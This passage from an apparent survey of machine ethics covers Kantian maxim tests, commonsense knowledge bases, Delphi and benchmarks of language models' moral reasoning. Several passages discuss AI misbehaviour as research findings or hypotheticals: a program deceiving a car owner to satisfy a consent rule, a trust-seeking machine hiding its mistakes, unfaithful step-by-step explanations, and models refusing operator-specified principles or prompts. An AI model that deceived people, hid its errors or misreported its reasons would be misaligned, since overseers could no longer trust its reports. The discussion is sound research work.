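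The program can also forbid something harmless when its facts are true. A driver takes a back road because it is empty and will get him home sooner. If everyone who wanted to get home sooner took that road, it would be jammed, so his method fails in the same way as Karli's promise. His real maxim may well be to take whichever road is quickest, which everyone could adopt, but people find that description by first seeing that he has done nothing wrong.

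Singh argues that Kantian ethics needs less data than consequentialism because a program only has to examine the structure of the maxim, and an act that affects a million people takes up no more space than an act that affects one. The maxim is compact, but to judge it the program has to predict how lenders, shopkeepers or drivers would respond if everyone acted on it, which has never happened. This may be harder than predicting the consequences of one false promise.

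### Wording a maxim so that it passes

In Millgram's account of the modern version of the procedure, an agent first identifies the maxim of the action. Philosophers have long worried that he can choose a maxim that suits him, which is known as the tailoring objection. Singh gives the example "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money." Few people are called John Doe, so trust would survive if all of them lied. Singh's program has no defence against this objection, and Singh leaves to future work the question of which circumstances are morally relevant.

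The choice of wording can also make an innocent act fail the test. Singh describes a worry that a man who marries a man acts wrongly because the human race would die out if all men did the same. Kantians reply that his maxim is to marry the man he loves, which everyone could adopt. They choose this wording using knowledge of why people marry, which the program lacks.

Olson omits circumstances from maxims because including them would let people tailor their maxims to pass the test. Replacing names with variables also removes "John Doe", since a law for every agent can't mention him. But it doesn't remove descriptions, so Karli could say that she wants money to cross Iceland on stilts. With a realistic assumption about trust, the few people who share this purpose could all make false promises without doing noticeable damage, and her maxim would pass. People can also redescribe the action.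 In Olson's example, Karli murders Jan but says that she "destroys a collection of cells", and the program might permit it. Olson concludes that FULL may reduce the need for human moral judgement without removing it.

Leaving circumstances out of a maxim also means that the program tests a much broader practice than the agent had in mind. A passer-by who sees someone drive a patient to hospital in a stranger's car judges the driver differently if an ambulance was available across the street. A maxim without circumstances can't contain the condition "when no ambulance is available". Even if the program's facts include the lack of an ambulance, the universal law would still cover everyone who wants to get a patient to hospital, including people with an ambulance beside them. The lie to the murderer raises the same difficulty, since Korsgaard's defence of it depends on the murderer hiding his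 intentions.

Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, let a plan include its circumstances but require the agent to state them as generally as his real reasons allow. They imagine an ambulance driver who turns on the siren in heavy traffic because he is late for a meeting with his boss. If he restricts his plan to meetings with his boss, it passes the test, because such occasions are rare and the city would not crack down. But if he would also use the siren when he was late to collect his children, the boss is not part of his reason. His real plan, which fails the test, is to use the siren whenever being on time is important and he can get away with it.

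This is a good answer when someone knows what the agent would do in other situations. It requires hypotheticals about both the agent and the world, and a short story may not provide enough information for either. Togelius makes a similar point in *A Procedural Critique of Deontological Reasoning* with a prototype game that learns its rules from what the player does. An action and its context usually fit several maxims, so an observer will pick the wrong one more often than not. The answer also fails to catch an agent whose real reasons are narrow. A driver who would misuse the siren only for meetings with his boss passes the test, although he is no better than his colleague.

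### Taking the parked car

In the hospital case, the agent's maxim is to take a parked car in order to get a patient to hospital in time. The corresponding universal law is that everyone who wants to get a patient to hospital in time takes a parked car. Whether this would still work depends on how car owners would react:

| Assumption about owners | Does taking a car still work? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
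| They would make their cars impossible to take | No | Impermissible |
| They would change nothing, because such emergencies are rare | Yes | Permissible |

Either assumption is plausible, and a programmer could defend whichever one produced the verdict he expected. Neither row includes the effect on the stranded owner. If car owners would continue to give in to threats, the test would also permit frightening him into handing over his keys. Kim and colleagues' condition about autonomy would take him into account, since he cannot carry out his plan to drive home if somebody else has taken his car.

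## Where the rules come from and what happens when one is missing

Taking the parked car passes or fails Kant's test depending on how car owners would react, and somebody has to give the program that fact. In the programs described so far, the builders mostly wrote such facts themselves, for one story at a time. Holmes and Winston needed two means-ends rules for Amy's afternoon, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord described a trolley scenario in 39 formulae. A program that judged stories written by strangers would need a library of rules covering much of everyday life.

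### Knowledge bases from experts and crowds

Cyc is a large, handwritten knowledge base. It stores facts and rules in a logical language called CycL, in which `(capitalCity ?X France)` is a query for the capital of France. Summers-Stay, Voss and Cassidy (2016) report in *Using a Distributional Semantic Vector Space with a Knowledge Base for Reasoning* that, for the phrase "rich ruler", the research version of Cyc returned a leader with great wealth and several leaders connected with someone named Rich. It did not return a measuring stick full of sugar and cream, because its carefully written rules allow only food to be rich in that sense.

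Writing rules by hand is slow and leaves gaps. When Summers-Stay and colleagues looked up 1,600 popular American first names in Cyc, it had information about the gender of somebody with that name for only 146. Cyc can also be hard to access. *(COMET-)ATOMIC 2020* (Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2020) leaves it out of a comparison of commonsense resources because the research licence no longer existed and a commercial one cost over a million dollars.

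Other projects collect small pieces of knowledge from large numbers of people. ConceptNet combines such contributions with existing databases. Its entries link two concepts by a relation, as in (dinner, AtLocation, restaurant). According to *Towards Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Systems for Commonsense Question Answering* (2019), it has over 21 million links across all its languages. About 3.4 million are in English, but Hwang and colleagues found that 90% of those concern categories or word meanings, for example that a mango is a fruit.

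*ATOMIC* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018) is closer to a library of means-ends rules because it describes what people do and what follows. It contains 877,000 if-then descriptions, such as "if X pays Y a compliment, Y will probably return it." Hwang and colleagues later combined ATOMIC with part of ConceptNet and new contributions to make ATOMIC-2020. To compare the resources, they took 3,000 random entries from each and had three paid workers rate each one.

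| Resource | Source of the entries | Number of entries | Share that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet | Crowd and existing databases | 3.4 million in English | 88.6% (commonsense part only) |
| ATOMIC | Crowd | 877,000 | 88.5% |
| ATOMIC-2020 | ATOMIC, part of ConceptNet, new crowd work | 1.33 million | 91.3% |
| TransOMCS | Automatic extraction from web text | 18.48 million | 41.7% |

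The raters accepted an entry if it was true at least sometimes, so these figures don't show how often the accepted entries hold. The last row suggests that automatic extraction makes a resource larger but less accurate. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019) describes an even larger resource of this type, ASER, with 194 million events taken from 11 billion words and word fragments.

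Even resources of this size leave a lot out. Only about 0.1% of ATOMIC's entries also appear in the commonsense part of ConceptNet, and 0.3% of ConceptNet's appear in ATOMIC. The overlap is small partly because ATOMIC covers social life and ConceptNet mostly covers physical objects. But Hwang and colleagues argue that no resource people build by hand will ever cover every situation.

### From separate entries to a means-ends rule

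Five relations in ATOMIC-2020 correspond to parts of a means-ends rule, and the event in each entry is the rule's method. The questions below paraphrase Hwang and colleagues and the definitions in *TransESC* (2023), a paper on emotional-support conversations.

| Part of the rule | Relation | Question | Sample entry | Entries | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | xIntent | Why does X do it? | X votes for Y: to give support | 72,677 | 93.1% |
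| Conditions | xNeed | What does X need to do first? | X runs out of steam: do something tiring | 128,955 | 87.7% |
| Effects on the agent | xEffect | What happens to X? | X runs out of steam: drinks some water | 115,124 | 80.8% |
| Effects on others | oEffect | What happens to other people? | X votes for Y: receives praise | 80,166 | 91.5% |
| Exceptions | HinderedBy | What could get in the way? | X adopts a cat: X is allergic to cats | 106,658 | 96.9% |

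A program could assemble a rule by taking one entry of each type for the same event, but any entry could be wrong. A rule with one goal, one condition and one effect of each kind has four parts. If the errors are independent, all four are acceptable only about 60% of the time (0.931 × 0.877 × 0.808 × 0.915).

The entries also lack the links that double effect requires. For the threat in the hospital example, they might look like this:

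```
X threatens Y    xIntent    to get Y's car keys
X threatens Y    oEffect    is afraid
X threatens Y    oEffect    hands over the keys
```

Nothing here connects the fear to the keys. If a program deleted the fear, it would still find that Y hands over the keys, so it would classify the fear as a side-effect. xIntent records why people do something, but not whether it works. Someone would have to add both pieces of information before a program could judge the threat.

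### COMET: generating the missing entries

*COMET* (Bosselut et al., 2019) introduced another way to fill gaps, which is to train a language model on entries from a knowledge base so that it learns to complete new ones. Given "take a nap" and the relation "Causes", for example, the model might produce "have energy".

Hwang and colleagues tested this on events that did not appear in the training entries. People accepted 84.5% of the completions from their best COMET model, and 73.0% of those from GPT-3, which was over 400 times larger but had seen only a few examples. Language models have improved greatly since 2020, so this comparison is weak evidence about current ones. It is more informative to compare a single model before and after training. GPT2-XL's acceptance rate rose from 36.6% to 72.5% after training on ATOMIC-2020. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the training may partly teach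 a model to express what it had already learned from text.

The gain was especially large for exceptions. People found only 1.3% of the hindrances GPT2-XL generated before training plausible, compared with 85% for the best COMET model. Knowing about exceptions is useful for moral judgement, because a program that doesn't know what could stop an ambulance will overestimate the chance that it arrives.

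When a stored library has no entry for an event, it returns nothing, and the program can report the gap. COMET returns an answer for any event, but people rejected about one in seven of the best model's answers. If the program stores COMET's answers alongside entries that people have checked, it should record which ones came from COMET.

### Moral Stories and small changes of detail

The resources above describe what people do but do not judge it. Moral Stories, a dataset by Emelin and colleagues, adds judgements. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, explains that paid contributors started from a social norm and wrote a short story around it. An invented entry for the hospital case could be:

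```
norm:                 you shouldn't take people's things without asking
situation:            Sam's neighbour is ill and must reach hospital soon
intention:            Sam wants to get him there in time
moral action:         Sam calls an ambulance
moral consequence:    the ambulance takes the neighbour to hospital
immoral action:       Sam drives him there in a stranger's car
immoral consequence:  the stranger has no way home
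```

Each entry gives two methods for the same goal, so it contains the kind of alternative Holmes's program needs. But the comparison is one-sided, because the contributor chose the norm first and wrote the actions to fit it. This entry does not mention that the ambulance may be late, which is the main reason to take the car.

Emelin and colleagues trained a classifier on the dataset to label actions as moral or immoral and reported 99.8% accuracy. Fitzgerald tested a similar classifier on the original stories and then on versions with small changes.

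| Change to the stories | Number of stories | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 99.55% |
| A different norm | 333 | 98.20% |
| Wording that suggests the wrong label | 328 | 71.65% |
| A detail that reverses the correct label | 188 | 51.58% |

In one story, a child gives her classmates cigarettes, which breaks a norm against pressuring people to start smoking. When Fitzgerald changed the gift to candy cigarettes, the norm no longer applied, though the sentence was almost the same.

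The accuracy of 51.58% is better compared with zero than with guessing, because these changes reversed the correct label and a classifier that ignored them would have been wrong nearly every time. This one followed 97 of the 188 changes, but only 6 of the 23 that replaced an object, such as the cigarettes. Fitzgerald chose the changes and the new labels, so people might dispute some of them, and the smaller groups don't allow precise estimates. Even so, the test shows that nearly perfect accuracy on the original stories did not mean the classifier had learned which details matter.

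A library could handle the cigarettes better by recording that tobacco is addictive and candy is not, so that the program derives different effects from the two gifts. But this works only if somebody has written an entry for candy cigarettes, or if the program can guess sensibly from related entries.

### Joining a knowledge base to word vectors

In *Semantic Vector Spaces for Broadening Consideration of Consequences* (2018), Douglas Summers-Stay proposes such a way of guessing. He argues that a machine with too simple a model of the world cannot avoid side effects it never considers, and that decades of building models by hand have not produced one that is complete enough. Knowledge bases are also rigid. If one contains the fact that gasoline causes a fire hazard, a query for what gasoline has a tendency to do returns no answer unless another rule connects "causes" with "has a tendency to".

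He wants to combine the knowledge base with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. A program computes the vectors from a large collection of text, so that words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors. Subtracting one vector from another gives a rough representation of the relation between the two words.

In one of his examples, a program knows two facts about a kitchen: a finger is on a cutting board, and people use a knife with a cutting board. Nobody has told it that the finger is in danger. It represents each fact by the step from one word's vector to the other's, and adds the steps:

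```
(cutting board − finger) + (knife − cutting board) = knife − finger
```

The cutting board cancels out, leaving a direct link from the finger to the knife. The program then applies a rule that things in such a chain could affect each other and concludes that the knife could affect the finger, a possible side-effect of chopping vegetables that no entry lists.

*Deductive and Analogical Reasoning on a Semantically Embedded Knowledge Graph* (Summers-Stay, 2017) turned this idea into a search. Given a start and an end, the program looks for a small set of facts whose steps add up to the distance between them. The facts don't have to fit together exactly. From "bears eat grubs" in one source and "insects live in dead trees" in another, the program can explain why a bear is digging in a dead tree, because "grub" and "insect" have similar vectors. A conventional knowledge base would need a rule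 that grubs are insects.

He tested the search on 906,000 facts from Cyc and ConceptNet, using pairs of concepts that he knew a chain connected.

| Steps in the chain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 100% | 65% | 37% | 35% | 22% | 30% | 31% |

The finger and the knife are two steps apart, and a program would miss about a third of the harms at that distance. The test also doesn't measure how many false chains the program would find between unrelated concepts. If false chains made it warn of danger constantly, people would soon ignore it.

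The links can be misleading because the calculation ignores the type of relation, so "gloves protect fingers" and "gloves injure fingers" would produce the same step. Summers-Stay also reports that the words closest to "safe" include "unsafe" and "dangerous", because people use them in similar contexts. He suggests representing a concept by a combination of its synonyms and subtracting its opposites, which should reduce this problem.

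Another weakness is that writers rarely mention what everybody knows. When Summers-Stay asked which bird is to a strawberry as a blue jay is to a blueberry, the vectors returned woodpeckers, chickadees and a raccoon, but not the red cardinal, because newspapers seldom discuss the colour of strawberries. Many everyday harms are equally obvious, so people rarely write about them. He expects machines will have to learn most physical consequences by acting in a safe environment.

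The search also needs an end point, so the program must already have some idea which harm to look for, but a query can name several possible end points at once. When Summers-Stay searched from "apple" to the sum of six colours, the program scored red and green near 1 and yellow at 0.72. A moral program could similarly search from each thing an act affects to a list of harms such as injury, death and fear. It could then ask a person about the strongest links instead of treating them as facts.

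### The doctor whose patients the library forgot

Suppose that the parked car in the hospital example belongs to a doctor who is on call. The program needs three pieces of background knowledge to work out the full cost of taking it:

```
1   taking a car strands its owner
2   a stranded on-call doctor cannot treat her patients,
        unless a colleague covers for her
3   a patient in an emergency dies if no doctor treats him
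```

As before, timely arrival is worth 100 and stranding the owner is worth −5. Suppose also that another patient's death is worth −100, and that there is a 0.5 chance that one of the owner's patients has an emergency before she finds another car. These numbers are invented.

| Library | Expected value of taking the car | Expected value of calling an ambulance | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three rules | 95 − 50 = 45 | 60 | Call an ambulance |
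| Rule 2 missing | 95 | 60 | Take the car |

One missing rule reverses the verdict, because without it the program cannot infer that the doctor's patients are without a doctor, and so it never applies Rule 3, which is still in the library. Its explanation would be that stranding one person is a small harm compared with the benefit of saving another, and each fact in this explanation would be true. With these values, the missing rule changes the verdict whenever the chance of an emergency is above 0.35.

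The principle of double effect would not catch the mistake, because the program cannot weigh a death it has not derived.

A verdict will be too lenient if the library is missing an alternative, but a missing side effect can also make it too harsh. Suppose the town has only one ambulance, and the library lacks the rule that using it would make a second caller wait. The program will then overrate the ambulance. If a driver took a car to keep the ambulance free for someone else, the program may judge the driver's choice to be wrong.

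Crowd-sourced entries might not fill the gap about the doctor. An entry for "X takes Y's car" would probably list what happens to most car owners, such as having to walk home, but Rule 2 depends on this particular owner's job. Word vectors are more promising, since "doctor" and "patient" often occur in similar contexts. A program could use that connection as a cue to check whether anyone depends on the owner, but it should not conclude from the vectors alone that a patient will die.

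### What an action leaves unchanged and what could stop it

The frame problem is the difficulty of specifying what an action leaves unchanged. Taking a car does not move the hospital, disconnect the phones or change the owner's name. With a library of 50 actions and 1,000 facts, a programmer might need up to 50,000 statements to cover every combination. The event calculus avoids this with the default rule that a fact holds until an event ends it.

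The default saves work but hides missing rules. The doctor's patients have a doctor before the agent takes the car. Without rule 2, nothing in the library makes this false afterward, so the program concludes that they still have a doctor and does not report that it lacks information about them.

Philosophers also use "frame problem" for the wider difficulty of deciding which consequences to consider. Briggs retells Daniel Dennett's story about three robots. The first fails because it overlooks an obvious consequence of its action. The second tries to work out all the consequences and gets stuck on irrelevant ones. The third fails because it is too busy listing the consequences to ignore. A moral program with hundreds of thousands of rules about effects would have a similar problem. Indexing the rules by goal helps it find methods, but a serious side-effect may follow from a rule unrelated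 to the goal.

For the qualification problem, the program similarly assumes by default that nothing will stop the ambulance until it learns of an obstacle, such as the collapsed bridge. ATOMIC-2020 has more than 100,000 entries for such obstacles. The raters' high acceptance rate shows that most of these obstacles are plausible, but the list may still be incomplete.

Both defaults make the methods that the library describes least completely look better than they should. Suppose a programmer adds an entry for borrowing a neighbour's van and fills in only the method and the goal. The program will assume that the van starts and that nobody else needs it. The ambulance will look worse than the van because its entry lists delays and exceptions. The programmer could reduce this bias by marking an empty list of effects as "unknown" instead of letting the program read it as "none".

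### Briggs's robot and the soda cans

Some gaps concern what people believe and intend, which a general library cannot list. Briggs illustrates this with a thought experiment about a robot in a room of soda-can towers. The robot's only ethical rule is not to knock down a tower that does not belong to its operator. The red tower belongs to someone who is absent, and the operator wants to destroy it.

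| Version of the robot | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Applies the rule to direct orders | It refuses to knock down the red tower, but drives into it when the operator orders it to go straight |
| Predicts the results of its movements and believes the operator | The operator claims that its sensor is faulty and the tower is really green |
| Trusts its sensors over the operator | The operator claims that the owner has given him the tower |
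| Stops believing the operator after an unethical order | The operator cannot trick it, but someone who mixed up the towers by mistake cannot correct the error |

The rule never changes and is trivial to program. The only difficulty is working out whether it applies. Briggs concludes that the robot has to distinguish a dishonest operator from a confused one. To do this, it must determine whether the operator is aware of the rule, whether he realises that his order will destroy the tower, and whether he still wants the robot to carry it out.

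Briggs suggests that the robot could ask the operator. If the operator orders it to go straight, it could reply that this would knock down the red tower, and an honest operator would apologise. A dishonest one could lie again, and the robot would have to judge his honesty from his own statements, a problem Briggs does not claim to have solved.

The argument is strong even though Briggs reports no trials, because each trick follows from how that version works. But its last step, that the robot has to infer people's intentions, depends on the robot having to work with people as well as protect towers. The version that stops listening does protect the red tower, so a robot that only guarded towers could manage without inferring anyone's intentions.

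In the parked car example, too, if the agent says that the doctor lent him her car, a program that accepts his claim as true will find no theft. A library can include the rule that people sometimes lie about permission, but not the fact that this person is lying now.

### Would better common sense be enough?

Cosmin Badea and Gregory Artus think that a machine with perfect knowledge could still go wrong. Their 2021 paper, *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, starts from Ludwig Wittgenstein's claim that no rule can contain the criteria for its own application. Any rule can therefore be interpreted in ways that fit its words but that its author would reject. A clarification doesn't solve the problem, because it needs interpreting too.

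One example comes from American football. Players invented the "flying wedge", in which the whole team linked arms in a V-shape and charged down the field in front of the player with the ball. No rule prohibited this. The authorities banned it because it was dangerous and dull to watch, and because it relied on brute strength. People wanted skill and flair from the game, but the rules did not mention either, and perhaps nobody realised how much they valued them until the wedge threatened them.

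Badea and Artus therefore separate two types of mistake. An instrumental mistake is an error about facts, such as overlooking the doctor's patients. A mistake of intention is an error about goals or limits. For example, suppose the program has all three rules about the doctor, the information that a colleague is covering for her, and a rule against taking a car without the owner's consent. It could get her to hand over the keys by falsely telling her that the hospital has sent somebody to collect her car for a free service. The program would have obeyed its rule and made no error about facts. The programmer can add that consent must be informed, but then has to specify how much the owner must know.

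Summers-Stay, by contrast, counts understanding what people want as part of common sense. In his example, a boy hits a baseball through a window and his mother tells him not to do that again. She could mean that he should never hit a ball, or never move his arms. He understands that she wants to protect fragile things, partly because he would be angry if somebody broke something of his. On this view, a program that deceives the doctor lacks a fact about the rule's purpose.

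This is a good objection if the fact also guides the program's choice. A program might correctly predict that its programmer would be horrified and deceive the doctor anyway, because its goal mentions only the patient and its rule mentions only consent. Better common sense lets the program interpret a rule as intended, but something must also make it choose that interpretation.

By this argument, misreadings are always possible, though they may be rare. A program with three methods in its library can misread a rule in only a few ways, and the trick with the free service requires an entry for deceiving people. Enlarging the library reduces instrumental mistakes but adds methods that might satisfy the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. A programmer who fills gaps in the library should therefore expect to revise the moral rules too.

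As a remedy, Badea and Artus propose giving the machine explicit values, such as honesty and respect for property, that take priority over its practical goals. They prefer to show the machine what these values mean through training and correction instead of defining them, an approach they call "Show, not Tell". They also recommend values that depend on people's reactions, because it is easier for a machine to find out whether people trust it than to measure whether it is honest.

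Badea and Artus do not test this proposal. Its obvious weakness is that "honesty" needs interpreting just as a rule does. They accept this and consider the ambiguity useful, because it leaves the machine free to find its own ways of being honest. But a machine whose goal is to have people trust it could also succeed by hiding its mistakes. If the doctor never discovers that the free service was a lie, she may trust the program more than before. Correcting the machine after each bad interpretation, as the football authorities did, works only when people notice the problem and can tolerate the first few failures.

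The most dependable part of their advice is to limit what a machine can do. They argue that a machine's misreadings put people at more risk as its power to affect the world grows, and they mention starting with a moral adviser that cannot act for itself. This protection does not rely on the machine interpreting things correctly. If an adviser recommends lying to the doctor, nothing happens until a person acts, and that person may notice the mistake. But if a patient has thirty minutes to reach hospital, the person being advised would have to notice it quickly.

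## Comparison and combination with language models

A language model can produce a verdict with reasons on the parked car in seconds, although nobody has written it a rule about ambulances or car keys. Its answer might also include the possibility that the car belongs to a doctor whose patients need her. This makes it hard to justify a hand-written library by the range of cases it covers. Better arguments for a library are that a solver applies a principle the same way every time and that a user can see which rules led to the verdict.

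### Delphi

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang et al., 2021) describes Delphi, a language model trained to predict how people judge everyday situations. Its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million judgements by crowdworkers, compiled from existing datasets such as Moral Stories. Delphi takes a short description and returns a short verdict. Its verdicts were that killing a bear is wrong, killing one to save a child is okay, and killing one to please a child is wrong. On unseen examples from the Norm Bank, Delphi gave the correct judgement 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general-purpose language model.

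The comparison with GPT-3 favors Delphi, because the test examples came from the same collection as Delphi's training data and GPT-3 had seen no examples of the task. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues report in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), the journal version of this work, that GPT-3 reached 82.8% with some examples in its prompt and GPT-4 scored 79.5% without any. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only a thousandth of the data. This suggests that the underlying model, which had already been trained on common-sense questions, had much of what Delphi needed.

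Delphi also made mistakes that few people would make, particularly on unusual queries such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs. Jiang and colleagues checked it for bias with 8,094 statements that combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, for example "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them overall, and with 6.07% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. It also classed eating with the left hand as normal in India and Sri Lanka, where many people consider it offensive.

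Its verdicts also leave out alternatives. Killing a bear to save a child is easier to defend if nobody could have frightened the bear away, but a reader can't tell from "it's okay" whether this affected the answer.

### How much current models notice

Newer models write long answers that discuss alternatives and consequences. MoReBench, a benchmark from 2025, tests such answers against criteria that philosophers wrote for each of its moral dilemmas. A criterion might require the answer to mention a particular person's interests. Even strong models met only about 60–75% of the criteria.

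In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that this result reflects the test more than the models. They gave models the philosophers' task of writing a list of criteria for each dilemma, then had another model check how many of the philosophers' criteria were on each list. The scores below are for 100 dilemmas and give more weight to important criteria.

| Model | Philosophers' points in its list | Score of its ordinary answer |
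|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

An ordinary answer thus leaves out many points that the same model produces when asked for a list. Anyone who uses a model to fill a library should therefore ask it to list a method's side-effects, not just to judge the method. The results in the table also call for caution, because a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Small models may notice this much, but a lenient checker might also accept a list of very general points.

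Zhu and Lazar then compared what each side had missed, using 11 models and 100 dilemmas. They chose these dilemmas because the philosophers seemed to have many points of their own about them.

| Type of point | Only in the philosophers' list | Only in the model's list |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences, harm or benefit | 917 | 878 |
| Practical wisdom or framing | 542 | 2,559 |
| Uncertainty and limits of perspective | 285 | 829 |
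| Duties, rights or autonomy | 237 | 397 |

The models added more than twice as many points as the philosophers, but many of the extra points were about how to reason or present the answer. On consequences, which matter most for a library, the models and philosophers were about even. The philosophers more often named effects on careers and reputations, or on institutions and society. Still, the models missed only 917 consequences across 1,100 lists, an average of fewer than one per dilemma for each model, even though the cases favoured the philosophers.

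Zhu and Lazar also had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria against MoReBench's own rule that a criterion should not depend on one line of argument. After the check, 44% of the criteria were reworded to be more general, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Some rise was inevitable, because a more general criterion is easier to meet. The new criteria also no longer separate strong models from weak ones. The small model Gemma 3 4B met 4,013 of the 4,581 rewritten criteria for good answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 met 3,956. The result is good evidence that the original scores were too low, but weaker evidence that the models weigh considerations well.

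### Whether models follow a principle they are given

A model that notices a consequence can still give it the wrong weight. In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can apply a specified order of priorities. They wrote 90 dilemmas about topics such as runaway trolleys, medical treatment and scarce resources. Each dilemma states the options and their consequences, so the model only has to choose. Ten models, with roughly 4 to 26 billion parameters, answered each dilemma with and without an explicit order. One order was to minimise harm to humans first, then to animals, then to robots. Another put avoiding direct harm to people above minimising total harm.

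Without instructions, nine of the ten models behaved most like the second order. Stating an order raised a model's average score only slightly, by 0.013 to 0.050 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each model made the wrong choice both with and without the instruction in 14.0% to 27.4% of the combinations of dilemma and order.

The trolley cases show where the instructions failed. All ten models switched the trolley to the side track in over 90% of runs. But when saving the five required pushing a man off a bridge, nine of the ten refused in more than half of the runs, even under an order that required pushing him. Refusing isn't necessarily a moral mistake, since many people would also refuse, as would a program that applies double effect. But an operator who specifies a principle can't rely on these models to apply it. A solver would push the man every time under that order and never under double effect,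 though it would apply a monstrous principle just as reliably.

Singh and colleagues note that larger models may behave differently and that some failures may come from how they phrased the instructions. They also counted every refusal to answer as a choice of inaction, which particularly affected GPT-OSS 20B because it refused 19.0% of prompts.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) raises the opposite worry, that models are too uniform. The researchers gave 13 models six dilemmas, including the trolley problem, a lifeboat and a broken promise. Other models then sorted more than 600 answers into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the answers, compared with about 20% for people. The average stage ranged only from 5.28, for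 a dilemma about stolen food, to 5.61, for the trolley problem. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to answer as a moral philosopher, made no significant difference.

Kasat and colleagues conclude that the models repeat a learned style whatever the problem. Their data support the claim about style, but a stage is a very coarse summary of an answer. An answer about a lifeboat and an answer about a promise can both appeal to universal rights and still use quite different facts. Kasat and colleagues also acknowledge that the models that sorted the answers into stages may be biased towards the kind of language that training rewards.

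### Whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

Explanations are an attractive feature of a language model's answer, but sometimes they plainly do not support it. In one CORDA dilemma, a maintenance worker and four prototype robots are in a burning high-rise. Singh and colleagues instructed the model Command-R 7B to minimise harm to humans first and to robots second. Its answer was to push the worker off a ledge to save the robots, on the grounds that this "prioritises human life over robot destruction" because the robots could help in future rescues.

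Kasat and colleagues looked for such mismatches more systematically. For most models, the stage of the reasoning roughly matched the stage that Kasat and colleagues assigned to the choice. A few, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often gave high-stage reasons for choices assigned to a lower stage. The mismatch was smallest in large models trained to reason at length. These results are hard to interpret, because people can make the same choice for reasons at any stage. For example, fear of prison or respect for property might lead someone to refuse to steal food.

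An explanation that fits the verdict can also mislead if something else produced the verdict. Kasat and colleagues cite experiments by Turpin and colleagues (2023) in which models' step-by-step explanations misrepresented what had caused their answers, and later work that found the same problem in newer reasoning models. Kasat and colleagues examined only what models wrote, and they hypothesize that training produces the language of moral reasoning without the reasoning. Zhu and Lazar also leave open whether models reach their judgements for the right reasons.

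A user can test a model's explanation with a hypothetical. Suppose the explanation is that taking the car is wrong because it strands the owner. The user can repeat the story but give the owner a second car. If the verdict stays the same, being stranded was probably not the deciding reason, although another reason could have been sufficient by itself.

In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) studied whether language models could serve as moral assistants that help people think a decision through. Their assistant first lists the possible actions and their consequences, then derives precepts for the situation from abstract values such as loyalty, and finally checks each consequence against the precepts. They tested 18 openly available models on the last two steps, but assumed that models can do the first, which is the step a library of means-ends rules performs.

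| Task | Best result |
|---|---|
| Rate how convincing a given derivation of a precept is | 41.6% agreement with people |
| Judge whether a given application of a precept is correct | 70.7% agreement with people |
| Write a derivation | 80.4% accepted |
| Write an application | 98.1% accepted |

The last two figures are less impressive than they look, because a classifier decided what to accept, and it agreed with human judges only about 75% of the time. The second row matters more for combined systems. The question had two possible answers, and the best model still got nearly three in ten wrong, so models like these would be poor at checking each other's moral reasoning. Galatolo and colleagues did not test models trained to reason at length, which might do better.

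A symbolic program needs no separate explanation, because it can print the steps that it took. For the threat against the car's owner, the trace could be:

```
1  the threat makes the owner afraid               library
2  he hands over the keys because he is afraid     library
3  without the fear, the patient does not arrive   deletion test
4  the fear is a means                             from 3
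5  a harmful means is forbidden                    double effect
6  the threat is impermissible                     from 4 and 5
```

If a user deletes line 2, the program can no longer derive line 6, so line 2 contributed to the verdict. But line 2 may still be false. Perhaps the owner heard that a patient was dying and handed over his keys out of sympathy, in which case his fear was not a means. The trace would then describe the computation accurately, even though the computation started from a wrong rule. A language model might well have suggested sympathy as the motive, but there would be no assurance that this affected its verdict. It is therefore reasonable to use the language model for suggestions and the solver for the verdict.

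### DelphiHYBRID, a tested combination

In the journal version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues tried two ways of correcting Delphi. The simpler one was to train it on more data that targeted its weak points. They selected 78,131 queries from the public demo, many about gender, race or other social identities, and paid people to correct Delphi's answers. The table gives the share of the human-rights statements that each version of Delphi got wrong.

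| Wording | Delphi | Delphi+, with the extra data |
|---|---|---|
| "Poor people have the right to ..." | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| "Poor people should have the right to ..." | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The second system, DelphiHYBRID, adds explicit rules and a solver. It judges an event as follows:

1. It splits the description into parts. "Shooting a bear to save your child" becomes "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
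2. GPT-3 writes paraphrases of the whole event, and the program filters out those that change the meaning.
3. Delphi judges the event, the parts and the paraphrases as positive, neutral or negative.
4. COMET generates likely intentions, needs and effects, such as that the shooter wanted to protect someone. The program counts the morally significant words among them and uses the counts to apply rules based on ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, which include not killing and not deceiving.
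5. The program marks every pair of judgements that conflict. A solver decides which judgements to keep, and a majority vote among those gives the verdict.

In step 5, the solver looks for the selection with the highest score:

```
score  =  total weight of the judgements kept
          + number of conflicting pairs
            in which it dropped at least one judgement
```

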